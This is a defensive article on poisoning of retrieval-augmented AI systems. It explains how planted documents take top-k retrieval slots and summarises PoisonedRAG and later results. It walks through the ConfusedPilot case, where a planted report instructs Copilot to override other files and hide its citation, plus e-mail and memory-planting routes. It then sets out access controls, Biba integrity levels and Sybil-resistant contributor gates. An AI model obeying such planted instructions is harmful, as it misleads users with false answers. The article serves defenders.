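# Safeguards against poisoned retrieval data: contributor controls and detection of suspicious bursts of similar documents

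## How planted documents change an AI system's answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that the system fetches from a stored collection. Customer-support assistants, company search tools and web search engines with written answers often work this way. An operator can keep the system current by replacing documents, without retraining the model. But anyone who can add or change a document can also try to change the system's answers. A poisoned document is one that an attacker has added or altered so that the system gives the answer the attacker wants.

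Two safeguards apply to the document collection itself. Contributor controls determine who may add or change documents. Burst detection checks for a sudden group of new documents that make the same claim. Evaluating either safeguard requires understanding how the system uses documents to answer a question.

### One question, step by step

Before anyone asks a question, the system processes each new document and adds it to the collection, a step called ingestion. Software first cuts the document into passages. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, used passages of 512 and 768 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Neighbouring passages overlapped by 64 or 100 tokens, so that a fact split by a cut might still appear whole in one of them. A second program then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts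 on similar subjects have embeddings that are close together.

When a question comes in, the system embeds it too, compares it with the stored passages and hands the closest k of them to the model. Engineers call these the top-k. Values of three to five are common in practice, according to Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

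Here q is the question's embedding, d is the passage's, and ‖q‖ is the length of q, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a shop's assistant receives the question "How long do I have to return a laptop?" Real embeddings are long (Thornton's had 384 or 1,536 numbers), but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question be (4, 3), which has length 5, and let the shop's returns policy be (15, 8), which has length 17. Their similarity is (4×15 + 3×8) / (5×17) = 84/85, or 0.988. The same sum for seven passages gives this ranking:

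| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Returns policy: laptops, 30 days | (15, 8) | 0.988 |
| Common questions about returns: 30 days | (12, 5) | 0.969 |
| How to pack a laptop for return | (3, 4) | 0.960 |
| When refunds arrive | (24, 7) | 0.936 |
| Laptop warranty | (8, 15) | 0.906 |
| Laptop battery care | (5, 12) | 0.862 |
| Opening hours | (0, 1) | 0.600 |

With k = 5 the model receives the first five passages, finds the 30-day limit in two of them and answers accordingly.

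Now an attacker adds a passage saying the limit is 10 days, with the embedding (21, 20). Its similarity is 144/145, or 0.993, so it ranks first and the warranty passage drops out. The model now receives two passages for 30 days and one for 10, and the answer depends on the model. If the attacker adds five such passages, each scoring above 0.988, they take all five places. The shop's own policy falls to sixth and never reaches the model, although nobody has changed it.

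### The two conditions, and the experiment that set them out

The modern literature on this attack starts with *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which derives two conditions for a poisoned document. The document must meet both to have much effect. Under the retrieval condition, it must rank among the top k results for the question. Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's answer when given that document.

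They tested this on three standard sets of questions, each with its own collection of texts. Natural Questions came with 2,681,468 texts and HotpotQA with 5,233,329, both from Wikipedia, while MS-MARCO came with 8,841,823 from the web. From each set they drew 100 questions with short factual answers and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They then added five texts per question to the collection. In the harder version of the attack, the attacker could not read the collection or query the search component or the model. The models tested were PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna.

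The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions to which the system gives the attacker's answer. With PaLM 2 it was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Across all eight models it ranged from 88% to 99%. Five texts make up about two in every million of the Natural Questions collection, and the rate stayed between 94% and 100% on a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages. The collection's size gave no protection because a planted passage competes only with the few passages that are close to the same question. In the laptop example, passages about opening hours and battery care make no difference, however many the shop stores.

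Zou and colleagues also ran attacks that met only one of the conditions. Texts that matched the question closely but asserted no answer reached the model almost every time, but succeeded on only 1% to 6% of questions. Texts built purely to steer the model never reached it, and succeeded on 1% or 2%. More worrying for an operator, plain false statements on the subject, with nothing added to help the search find them, succeeded on 69% of questions in Natural Questions, 57% in MS-MARCO and all of them in HotpotQA. An attacker may therefore need no technical knowledge of the search.

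### What later work has confirmed and qualified

Those figures describe a simple system with 2023-era models, and researchers have since varied nearly every part of it.

Retrieving more passages weakens the attack but does not prevent it. Zou and colleagues found that success fell once k, the number of passages retrieved, exceeded the number of planted texts, because clean passages then filled the remaining places. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, repeated the attack with k = 50, so that planted passages made up at most a tenth of what the model received. GPT-3.5 still gave the attacker's answer to 67%, 87% and 64% of questions on the three sets, compared with 92%, 98% and 89% in the original experiment.

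Pereira and colleagues compared 432 configurations and found the opposite effect. Raising k from 2 to 5 made a poisoned passage about nine percentage points more likely to reach the model. The two results are compatible because a larger k can add only clean texts when the planted ones already rank at the top, but it can also retrieve planted texts that rank lower.

The search component matters more. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the list. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions with GPT-4o fell from 88% to 13% once the system split documents and reranked the pieces. Part of that drop may be due to the size of the pieces, which were 128 to 512 characters long, or about ninety words at most. A short planted text that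 breaks apart at that size would fit whole into the passages Pereira and colleagues used. But an attack designed for splitting and reranking succeeded 92% of the time, though its main form relied on stand-in models of the same type as the target's.

Thornton found the same sequence with a different measure. Combining keyword search with embeddings cut the retrieval rate of one kind of planted pair from 38% to zero, but attacks aimed at both kinds of search raised it to between 20% and 44%.

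Newer models resist planted documents better, but unevenly. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) limited PoisonedRAG to one document per question. It succeeded on 30% to 46% of questions with GPT-5.5, compared with 61% to 73% with the much smaller Mistral-7B. Other single-document attacks did far better against GPT-5.5, succeeding on up to 91% of questions. Thornton gave five models the same poisoned material in 15 scenarios and recorded success rates from 47% (GPT-5.3) to 93% (Llama 4). *Architecture Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which systems built on Anthropic's Claude models resisted markedly better than systems built on other model families under identical conditions. Changing models therefore changes an operator's risk by an amount that depends on the attack.

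Most of these experiments also count a success whenever the planted answer appears in the output, which can include answers that mention a claim only to reject it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) used two methods to score the same 100 HotpotQA answers, produced with one poisoned passage and no defence. Text matching counted 60 successes, while a language model acting as judge found that only 35 answers endorsed the claim and left 9 undecided. This error affects the original result less. When Zou and colleagues checked answers by hand in the harder version of their attack, the success rates changed by at most five points, presumably because a model given five planted passages is unlikely to reject their claim.

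The "above 90%" figure is sound for the system that Zou and colleagues tested. The same texts would probably succeed much less often against a current system with a reranker and a recent model. Texts written for the current system might succeed about as often as the originals did.

### Who plants the documents

The experimenters put the documents into the collection themselves, so none of these rates account for whether an attacker could do the same. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *ToxicRAG* that their study does not cover whether a real deployment would grant an attacker that access. For an operator, this is the first question to settle, and the answer depends on who the attacker is. A contributor is any person, account or program that can add or change documents, and write access is the permission to do so, as distinct from permission to read.

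An outsider has no such permission and uses a channel the operator has left open, such as a public web page the system copies, a wiki anyone can edit or a form that accepts files. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Outsiders usually struggle to plant enough documents. Zhurekbay and colleagues point out that someone who can edit one public paragraph may be unable to place several coordinated documents.

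A contributor can get around that limit by using many accounts to pose as several independent people, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Five accounts can each add one of the five texts from the PoisonedRAG experiment without any account doing anything unusual.

An insider has valid rights or has taken over the account of someone who does. Insiders can add documents in the ordinary course of work. They can also alter a document that the organisation already trusts, which creates no new document.

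### Where the defences are, and what the two safeguards assume

Research on defences has mostly concentrated on stages after the collection is poisoned. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 studies published up to 30 April 2026 and classifies them by the first point at which the attack or defence acts. The attacks start by poisoning the collection in 42 of the 64 studies mainly about attacks, but only 4 of the 56 studies mainly about defences cover defences that first act at that point.

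Even that small number overstates the field's progress. Of the four, D-RAG covers access control and records of where documents came from, and *Proof-Carrying Answers* attaches cryptographic records of origin to the evidence behind an answer. RAG-Forensics and *Who Taught the Lie?* trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible, so they apply after the harm is done. As the survey describes them, none of the four monitors the rate at which documents arrive.

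Another team would arrive at somewhat different counts, because Xu and colleagues used a language model to screen papers and experts then chose 132 of the 552 eligible works. The survey also covers research papers, not working practice, and companies were restricting who may edit their files long before RAG existed. Still, the gap of 42 to 4 is too wide to be explained by the choice of papers.

One likely cause is how researchers define the defender. Zhurekbay and colleagues assume a defender who does not control everything that enters the collection. Thornton assumes one who cannot prevent the first insertion, and Munir and colleagues assume one who can do only light processing of the stored documents. Under these assumptions, the defender can act only between the search and the answer.

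Munir and colleagues built a filter that cut the attack success rate from 67% to 3%, from 87% to 14%, and from 64% to 4%. When attackers reworded their texts to evade it, the success rate on Natural Questions rose to 32%. An extra check by a language model lowered that to 15% but took 16 to 19 seconds per question. No such filter removes the poisoned document, which stays in the collection for the next question.

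Contributor controls restrict additions to the collection, which the experiments assume an attacker can make. These controls depend on demanding assumptions: the operator knows every route into the collection, each account corresponds to a real person or program whose activity the operator can limit, and most of those with write access are honest and still control their accounts. Where these assumptions hold, outsiders cannot add documents, but a malicious insider still can because they have legitimate permission.

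Burst detection looks for documents on one subject or claim arriving well above their usual rate. It relies less on assumptions about contributors than on assumptions about the attack. The operator must know the usual rate, and the attacker must need several documents, add them close together in time and make them similar enough for software to group. Some evidence suggests that planting more documents helps an attacker. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, success rose with each added text until the planted ones filled the top k, and Pereira and colleagues found that copying poison into a second database raised success by about six percentage points. Because the method counts documents from all accounts together, spreading them over many accounts does not hide them. But it cannot detect an attack that needs only one document. Lu and colleagues succeeded with a single document on 61% to 91% of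 questions, though on collections of only a few hundred to about nine thousand passages.

### Measuring a detector

Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate documents or uploads that it flags. Judging a detector requires both, since one that flags everything has perfect recall but a false-positive rate of 100%.

Suppose a collection receives 10,000 legitimate uploads in a month, along with 20 attacks of one upload each. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 18 of the attacks and 100 legitimate uploads. A reviewer then has to check 118 alarms, of which about 15% are real. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1% and recall stays the same, the detector flags only 10 legitimate uploads, so 18 of 28 alarms are real. Because attacks are rare, a small change in the false-positive rate can affect the reviewer's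 workload more than a large change in recall.

Recall also depends on the attack, and can be much lower on one attack than on another. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the similarity scores of the retrieved passages, with its threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%. It intercepted 59 of the 60 answers that contained the planted claim when one of the five passages was poisoned, but none when all five were, because there were no clean passages for the planted ones to differ from.

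## Finding and restricting the ways into a document collection

The experiments described so far started with the poisoned text already in the collection. To keep it out, an operator needs a list of every route by which text enters. Most collections import text automatically from other systems, and anyone who can write to one of those systems is a contributor, so there are usually more contributors than people whose job is to edit documents.

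### The inventory

For each route, the operator should ask who can write to it, who can edit the text later, and whether the system indexes changes without review. The answers below are common defaults and may differ by product.

| Route | Who can write | Who can edit later | Indexed without review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | Any account with an upload button | The uploader | Often, within minutes |
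| Shared drives | Anyone with edit rights to the folder, including through shared links | The same people | Yes, at the next scan |
| Wikis | Often all staff; on a public wiki, anyone | Any other editor | Yes |
| Support tickets | Staff or customers | The sender and the support team, by replying | Yes, if the system indexes tickets |
| E-mail | Anyone who knows an address | Usually nobody | Yes, if the system indexes mailboxes |
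| Automatic connectors | Everyone who can write to the connected system | The same people | Yes |
| Scraped pages | The site's owner, and often its commenters | The same people, and any later owner of the site | Yes, at the next visit |
| Notes by AI agents | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads | The agent | Usually |

Edits made after approval are easy to overlook. A contributor can submit a harmless document, wait for approval and then change it. If the index updates when the file changes, it will then contain text that no one has approved.

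A connector is a program that copies documents from another system on a schedule. It appears in the access list as one account, but if 400 people can edit the drive it copies, it adds 400 contributors.

E-mail lets in outsiders who have no account. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's files and messages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could steal company data by sending an e-mail that nobody had to click. Fortune (2025) reported that the attack bypassed protections meant to limit users to their own files. Microsoft told the magazine that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. An attacker could also have used this route to plant a false answer, because a stranger's text reached the assistant alongside the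 company's own.

The newest route is through the notes that some AI assistants save between sessions and fetch later, much as they fetch documents. Microsoft has observed numerous attempts on the public web to plant such notes. A site offers a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, including an instruction to remember some company as the best supplier. In Microsoft's illustration, a finance chief gets that recommendation weeks after clicking. The note is written from the victim's own account, so checking the writer's identity doesn't reveal the attack. Xu and colleagues list three similar attacks from research, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, in which planted records affect an agent's later searches, plans or actions.

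The inventory should also list people who can write to the index directly, without adding or editing a document, such as administrators with the database password and developers who run the ingestion scripts.

### Why read permissions do not solve the problem

Many company assistants already check permissions and retrieve only the documents that the employee asking may open. This protects confidentiality, but it does not by itself prevent poisoning, which compromises the integrity of the stored information. An attacker who plants a false document can share the file with the victim, which gives the victim permission to open it and allows the assistant to retrieve it.

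RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The name comes from "confused deputy", a computer security term for a program with broad rights that someone with fewer rights tricks into misusing them. Their fictional company kept its files on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Alice, a regional manager, wrote a sales report showing growth. Without needing to alter that report, Eve, a saleswoman under her, wrote a false one showing a collapse and shared it with Alice and with Bob, the sales director.

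Eve's false report failed on its own. When Bob asked about sales, Copilot gave both versions with a link to each, so he could see the conflict. Eve then wrote in the document that it overrode all others, and Copilot gave only her version. She next asked Copilot, in the same text, not to cite the document for privacy reasons, which removed the link that would have led Bob to her. When she also marked the text as confidential, Copilot refused to answer the question, even though Alice's report was still available. The false report's initial failure offers little reassurance, since it is a single demonstration and plain false statements often succeeded in the PoisonedRAG experiments.

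The team also timed the attacks, using between 100 and 500 genuine documents on the topic. One planted document alongside 100 genuine ones changed the answer after 74 seconds. The slowest case, with 50 planted documents alongside 500 genuine ones, took 712 seconds, or about 12 minutes. A weekly check of the drive would therefore come too late to prevent harm.

In one of their tests, they cut the number of genuine documents that the attacker's account could read from 500 to 250. With five planted documents, Copilot's answer then took 587 seconds to change, up from 336. Tighter read permissions therefore delayed the attack by about four minutes but did not stop it.

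Copilot also kept using the false report for an average of 42 seconds after it was deleted, with a citation that led to a dead link. It kept using text that Eve had edited out of a surviving document for 74 seconds. These periods are short, but Bob may save the answer in his own report, where the false figures would remain under an honest author's name after the original file is gone.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested the 2024 version of Copilot and measured how fast the attacks worked, but reported no success rate. Microsoft's response is hard to establish. Mandy (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, an article for the data-security company Symmetry Systems, writes that Microsoft took the lead in contacting the researchers after they presented the work at the DEF CON hacking conference. Symmetry's chief executive supervised the research, and the company sells tools for this kind of problem. Montalbano,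 in *ConfusedPilot Attack Can Manipulate RAG-Based AI Systems*, reports that Microsoft did not immediately answer a request for comment from the trade publication Dark Reading. Montalbano credits Microsoft with "practical mitigation strategies", but Mandy uses that phrase for the research team's own advice, and neither article mentions a fix.

*ConfusedPilot* attributes the vulnerability to the model's failure to separate instructions from data, and to the lag between a change to a file and the update of the index. The project page of the same name gives improper access control as the main cause. But Eve had an ordinary right to save a report and share it with her managers, and few companies would take that away. She had an advantage because the index treated every shared file as equally good evidence. It therefore makes more sense to restrict permission to add files to the index, which an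 operator can separate from permission to save them.

### The Biba model

Kenneth Biba set out rules for keeping trusted and untrusted data apart in 1977. His model gives an integrity level to every subject, meaning a person or program, and to every object, such as a file. If i(x) is the level of x and a higher number means more trustworthy, the two main rules are:

- Subject s may read object o only if i(o) ≥ i(s), known as "no read down".
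- Subject s may write to object o only if i(o) ≤ i(s), known as "no write up".

The first rule keeps unreliable information away from trusted subjects, and the second keeps unreliable subjects from corrupting trusted data. Another rule forbids a subject to request access at a level above its own. This prevents the confused-deputy problem, in which an untrusted user gets a trusted program to act on the user's behalf.

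Suppose a company assigns level 3 to policies that someone has checked, level 2 to staff wiki pages, and level 1 to tickets, e-mails and scraped pages. An assistant that answers policy questions runs at level 3, so it may read only the policies. An employee at level 2 may write wiki pages and tickets but not policies. If the company puts all three levels in one index, the assistant breaks the rule against reading lower-level text as soon as it fetches a ticket, and readers should then trust its answers no more than they would trust a ticket.

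The Bell–LaPadula model, a classic set of secrecy rules developed for government in the 1970s, lets people read files at or below their clearance level and write to files at or above it. A clerk with no clearance may add a page to a top-secret file that he cannot open. This reveals no secrets, but the clerk can put anything he likes in the file. A company can therefore enforce confidentiality perfectly and still leave its most sensitive collection open to poisoning.

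Biba's first rule has a price. A ticket may hold the only description of a new printer fault, and a strict system would never use it. Biba also proposed a looser policy, the low-water mark, which allows the subject to read down but lowers its level to that of the least trusted thing it has read. For an answer built from k passages, this gives:

i(answer) = min(i(d₁), i(d₂), …, i(dₖ))

The system can show this trust level beside the answer and refuse to save the answer in a collection with a higher level. If the label stayed with the text, Eve's figures would not become trusted data just because Bob's report included them.

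In a mixed index, though, the labels soon lose their value. If one in ten retrieved passages has level 1, independently of the others, the chance that an answer contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, with k = 5, and 65% with k = 10. Staff would learn to ignore a warning that appeared so often. RoyChowdhury and colleagues add that the work of managing labels has kept information-flow tracking systems from being adopted in practice. It takes less work to use only two or three levels and attach them to whole collections instead of single documents.

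The model also does not specify how a useful ticket could become a trusted article. David Clark and David Wilson addressed that gap in 1987 with a model in which trusted data may change only through approved procedures. For a document collection, the approved procedure is some form of review.

### The controls and their costs

Least privilege means giving each account only the rights its work requires. The most useful step here is to separate permission to file a ticket or save to a shared drive from permission to add documents to the index. The operator then removes edit rights that nobody uses, such as those of people who have changed jobs. This takes regular administrative work. It also leaves fewer people able to correct a page, so mistakes stay on it longer, and an out-of-date page misleads the assistant just as a poisoned one does.

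Each connector should have its own account, which can only read from its source and write to its own part of the collection. A stolen connector password then exposes only that part, and the operator can tell from the logs which connector added a document, but there are more passwords to manage. Separate accounts don't keep out poisoned text, because a connector with correct permissions will still copy a poisoned page from its source.

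A staging area holds new and changed documents where the assistant cannot search them. A program moves them to the live index once they pass the checks the operator requires. Copilot's answers changed within 74 seconds, so a check has to happen before indexing to be of much use. The index should hold the exact version the reviewer saw, so any later edit should go back to staging.

Holding new documents in a queue until someone releases them causes delays, and most of the documents delayed are legitimate. If the payroll office changes a deadline at noon, the assistant gives the old one until somebody releases the new page. Removals need a faster route, because the same queue would also delay the removal of a poisoned document. But an attacker can do harm by deleting a correct policy, so the fast route should hide a document and keep a copy that someone can restore.

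Requiring a second person's approval prevents authors from releasing their own changes. Andrew Bolster of the software company Synopsys compared this with the approval that companies already require for public marketing and technical documents. He told ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot could have serious vulnerabilities after researchers reveal data leak issues* that internal knowledge bases should likewise record each document's origin and whether it is approved for company-wide use. The main drawback is the time approvers spend. Someone who approves fifty routine edits in a row may also not read the next one. Approvers also have to know the subject well enough to recognize a false detail that looks correct, such as a wrong returns deadline.

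Operators can put Biba's levels into practice by keeping separate collections. For example, a policy assistant searches only the policy collection, while the support team searches tickets through another screen that labels them as unchecked. When a question needs both collections, the operator has to accept a poorer answer or let the assistant search the tickets too. Write access also has to be separated, because an attacker who takes over an account that can write to every collection can bypass the levels.

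Logs record who made each change, when, through which route and with whose approval, along with the text before and after. They don't prevent poisoning by themselves, but they give an operator who finds one poisoned document a quick way to find others from the same account. They also preserve deleted text, whereas in the ConfusedPilot case Eve's deleted report left only a dead link. Logs take storage and contain personal data about employees. Editors and administrators should not be able to alter them, because the logs record their actions.

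Even with these measures, the divisions will be imperfect. According to the ConfusedPilot project page, a perfect access hierarchy is very hard to create, with or without an AI assistant.

### What official guidance asks for

The fullest government advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA addressed the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure in its notice, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

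Several of its recommendations match the controls above. Organisations should check data before ingestion and should not store anything suspicious. Once data is ingested, they should protect it against insiders as well as outside attackers. They should keep an append-only record of changes, which people can add to but not remove from, so that no single party can alter data unnoticed. They should add each updated item as a new entry with the changes documented, and the person who made the revision should sign it cryptographically. The agencies concede that an operator may still need to delete old material, which is hard to reconcile with an append-only record.

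Much of this advice concerns training data, and its access control scheme does not fully work against poisoning. NSA advises organisations to classify data by sensitivity and to give an AI system's output the same classification as its input. When inputs differ, the output should take the highest sensitivity level among them to protect secrecy, but the lowest trust level to protect integrity. For example, a company's published returns policy is no more secret than a public web page, but only the policy should determine the answer to a question about returns. Operators who follow the guidance therefore also need a separate label for trustworthiness.

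For access controls, the agencies refer readers to SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST. The catalogue predates RAG, but its controls for least privilege, separation of duties and two-person approval apply to a document index as they would to a payroll system.

In *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, names insiders, prompts, the initial loading of data and unverified suppliers as sources of poisoned data. It recommends fine-grained permissions in the embedding database and strict partitions between datasets. Their stated purpose is to stop one class of users from reaching another's data, so an operator who implements the partitions only for reading will satisfy the wording but leave the index open to poisoning. OWASP's 2026 list keeps both data poisoning and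 embedding weaknesses among its ten categories, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Planted text is a serious concern partly because it remains after a session ends and can affect every later session that reads from the same store, as the security vendor Invicti points out in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*.

### A help desk before and after

For example, a company help desk might use an assistant that answers staff questions from a single index. Twelve editors write its articles. Another 3,000 employees can file tickets, which the system indexes so that the assistant can reuse old solutions. One web connector copies pages from a software supplier's manuals and from a public user forum. Two administrators hold the database password, so 3,015 accounts can change the index, including the connector's. Anyone who can post on the forum can also add text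 to the index through the connector, and the company cannot count those people.

The company now makes these changes:

- Tickets go to a separate collection that only the support team can search.
- The connector drops the forum, and its copies of the manuals go to staging.
- An editor's article needs approval from another editor, and a copied manual page needs approval from one.
- Only a release program and the two administrators can write to the live index.

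| Contributor | Could change the index alone, before | Can change it alone, after | Can change it with an editor's approval, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Staff who file tickets | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Web connector | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Administrators | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Release program | did not exist | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3,015 | 3 | 13 |

The 3,000 employees still have some indirect influence, because any of them can file a ticket with a false solution that an editor might turn into an article. The supplier's writers, and anyone who breaks into the supplier's site, can still get text to an editor through the connector.

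Suppose the editors make 60 changes a week, the connector brings in 90 changed pages, and each takes four minutes to check. Checking then takes 600 minutes a week, or 50 minutes for each of the 12 editors, and most of that time is spent on pages from the connector. If the company copies only the manuals for software it uses, and this cuts the 90 pages to 20, the work drops to about 27 minutes each. But the assistant can then no longer use the old tickets, so editors have to write up the solutions that staff ask about most.

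If each editor's account has a 2% chance per year of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance that an attacker gets at least one of the twelve in a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. Before the changes, one account was enough. Now an attacker needs two, one to write an article and one to approve it, and the chance of getting at least two is 2.3%.

An attacker with only one account needs an honest editor to miss the false article. If editors miss one in four, the yearly chance that a false article reaches the index through the editors rises to about 7%. If the attacker can submit four different false articles and nobody investigates the rejections, the chance rises to about 15%, which removes most of the benefit of the second approval. A rejected article should therefore prompt a check of the account that sent it. Assuming that editors' accounts are compromised independently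 is also optimistic, because one convincing fake login page could catch several editors at once.

Identity checks and quotas can further reduce the risk from the editors' accounts. The other three accounts need different controls because no reviewer checks their changes before they reach the index. The company can reserve the administrators' password for emergencies, let the release program accept only documents with a recorded approval, and send the logs of all three accounts to a system that none of them can change.

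## Vetting contributors and limiting each one's influence

The help desk knows its twelve editors. A public wiki, a customer forum or a preprint server (a site where researchers post papers before peer review) takes text from strangers. Its operator has to decide which strangers to admit, how much each may add, and how far any one of them can affect an answer. Most operators combine several of these gates:

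| Gate | What an attacker needs to get past it | Honest people it hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | A stolen, borrowed or forged identity | People who need anonymity or lack papers |
| Endorsement by a member | One careless or corrupt member | Newcomers without contacts |
| Account age | Patience, or an old account bought from its owner | Someone who spots an error today |
| Record of accepted work | A supply of harmless contributions | Experts who contribute once |
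| Quota | More accounts or more time | Prolific contributors |
| Reputation score | A period of good work before the attack | Newcomers, and people who write on disputed subjects |

An attacker who can pass one of these gates can often pass it again under another name, so how well a gate protects a collection depends largely on how difficult or expensive it is to open a second account.

### Why one party can pose as many

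Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the standard analysis of Sybil attacks, concerns peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files for one another without a central server. Such a network keeps several copies of a file in case one of the machines is hostile, but the copies give no protection if one machine holds them all under different names. Douceur argued that nobody can prevent this under realistic conditions without a trusted authority to confirm that each identity belongs to a different party.

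If no central authority vouches for newcomers, a member of the network can test them itself. The only direct proof that two newcomers are distinct is a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles at the same time. But the weakest honest member must also be able to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that member's resources can pass as ρ different members. For example, an attacker whose server is fifty times as fast as the slowest laptop on the network can get fifty identities. The tests must also run simultaneously, because otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle after another under new names and get unlimited identities.

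The alternative is to rely on members who are already in. Suppose a newcomer gets in once q members vouch for it. An attacker who holds q identities can then vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with a single weak machine can multiply itself if the honest members test newcomers at different times. It divides the honest members into groups of q and presents a different name to each group in turn, which gives

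g = ⌊C / q⌋

false identities, where C is the number of honest members and the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 honest members and five vouchers per newcomer, g is 20. If the network's votes are safe as long as fewer than half of the identities are hostile, they are now safe only as long as fewer than 2.5% of the actual parties are.

Douceur concluded that a network without an authority would need members with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests of all members, and more members vouching for each newcomer than there are hostile members. He thought large networks could not meet these conditions.

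Many document collections have an authority that can verify contributors' identities. A company's personnel department knows whom it employs and can give each person one account. An open collection usually relies on an outside authority by asking for a phone number or a university e-mail address, so its protection is only as good as the phone company's or the university's checks. Douceur warned that apparently unrelated changes to an outside mechanism can undermine the system that depends on it. Later research did not solve the problem of one party holding many identities. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, about half of the published papers either proposed certification by an authority or described the problem without solving it, and certification works only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity.

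The operator of an open collection therefore can't tell how many people are behind its accounts, but it can make accounts harder to obtain and limit each account's influence.

### Wikipedia's protection levels

Wikipedia applies most of its restrictions to pages. Anyone can edit a typical article on the English edition, and the change appears at once. Administrators raise the protection of a page when vandalism or a dispute gives them reason to:

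| Protection | Who can change what readers see |
|---|---|
| None | Anyone |
| Pending changes | Anyone, but a reviewer must first accept edits by new or unregistered editors |
| Semi-protection | Accounts at least 4 days old with at least 10 edits |
| Extended confirmed protection | Accounts at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits |
| Full protection | Administrators |

The age and edit thresholds affect a Sybil attack differently. An age requirement delays an attacker but adds little work for each extra account, because all the accounts can age at the same time. The attacker has to make edits separately for each account. At a minute per edit, 500 edits take 8 hours and 20 minutes, and three accounts take 25 hours, though a script or a language model can make the edits much faster. If someone notices that an account reached 500 through trivial edits, administrators can withdraw the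 right.

Pending changes is a form of the staging described earlier, limited to the least-known contributors. Reviewers look for vandalism and other obvious faults, but they do not certify that a statement is true. Wikipedia stores both the accepted version of a page and the newest one, so an operator who copies its pages has to make sure that the program takes the accepted version.

Administrators mostly respond to trouble, so pages that already attract attention have the strongest protection. An attacker who wants to change an answer about an obscure product or a minor historical figure will usually find that anyone can edit the page.

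### arXiv's endorsements and its monthly limit

arXiv, the largest preprint server, attaches its rules to people. Someone submitting to a field for the first time generally needs an endorsement from an established author in it. An endorser must have written a certain number of papers in that field, and arXiv counts only papers submitted between three months and five years ago. A newly admitted account therefore can't immediately bring in others, and an author who stopped publishing long ago loses the right to endorse. Endorsers should know the person or look at the paper, but they do not have to check that it is correct.

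Until January 2026, an academic e-mail address was enough to exempt a new arXiv author from endorsement. Gault (2026) reports on the technology site 404 Media that arXiv dropped this exemption as part of a long fight against low-quality AI-written papers. Newcomers now depend more on a person's judgement and less on a university's e-mail system. But one endorsement is enough, so in Douceur's terms q is 1, and a single corrupt endorser could admit any number of false authors. arXiv's remaining protections are that volunteer moderators look at submissions before they appear and that it can revoke an endorser's right to endorse.

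The endorsement requirement addresses only part of the surge in submissions. arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, told Singh (2025) that the surge came mainly from new submitters, not long-time contributors. A year later, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a fairly small share of authors was sending many poor papers. He said these papers took up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time and delayed good papers by days or weeks. Only a quota can stop authors who already have an endorsement from doing this.

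Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that people could once write only so many papers, and moderators restricted those who submitted far more than that. AI tools have removed that practical limit, and arXiv calls the new rule a stopgap while it works out better practice. According to the news site The Insider, rejected papers count towards the monthly limit, a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, and an older limit of three papers under consideration at once still applies.

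Counting rejected submissions toward the quota makes sense for a collection at risk of poisoning, because it limits retries. If reviewers miss one false document in four, as in the help-desk example, cutting an attacker's attempts from four to two lowers the chance of getting one accepted from 68% to 44%. But counting submissions only against the uploader lets a group avoid the limit by switching uploaders. telescoper (2026), a blogger who relayed the announcement, expected large collaborations to take turns submitting, and an attacker with several accounts can do the same. Under this quota, three submitters can plant five documents in one month, while a single submitter needs three months.

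The limit mostly doesn't cover revisions. arXiv restricts replacements of a paper to one a week, but only after the fifth version, so an operator who indexes such a source still has to send new versions back to staging.

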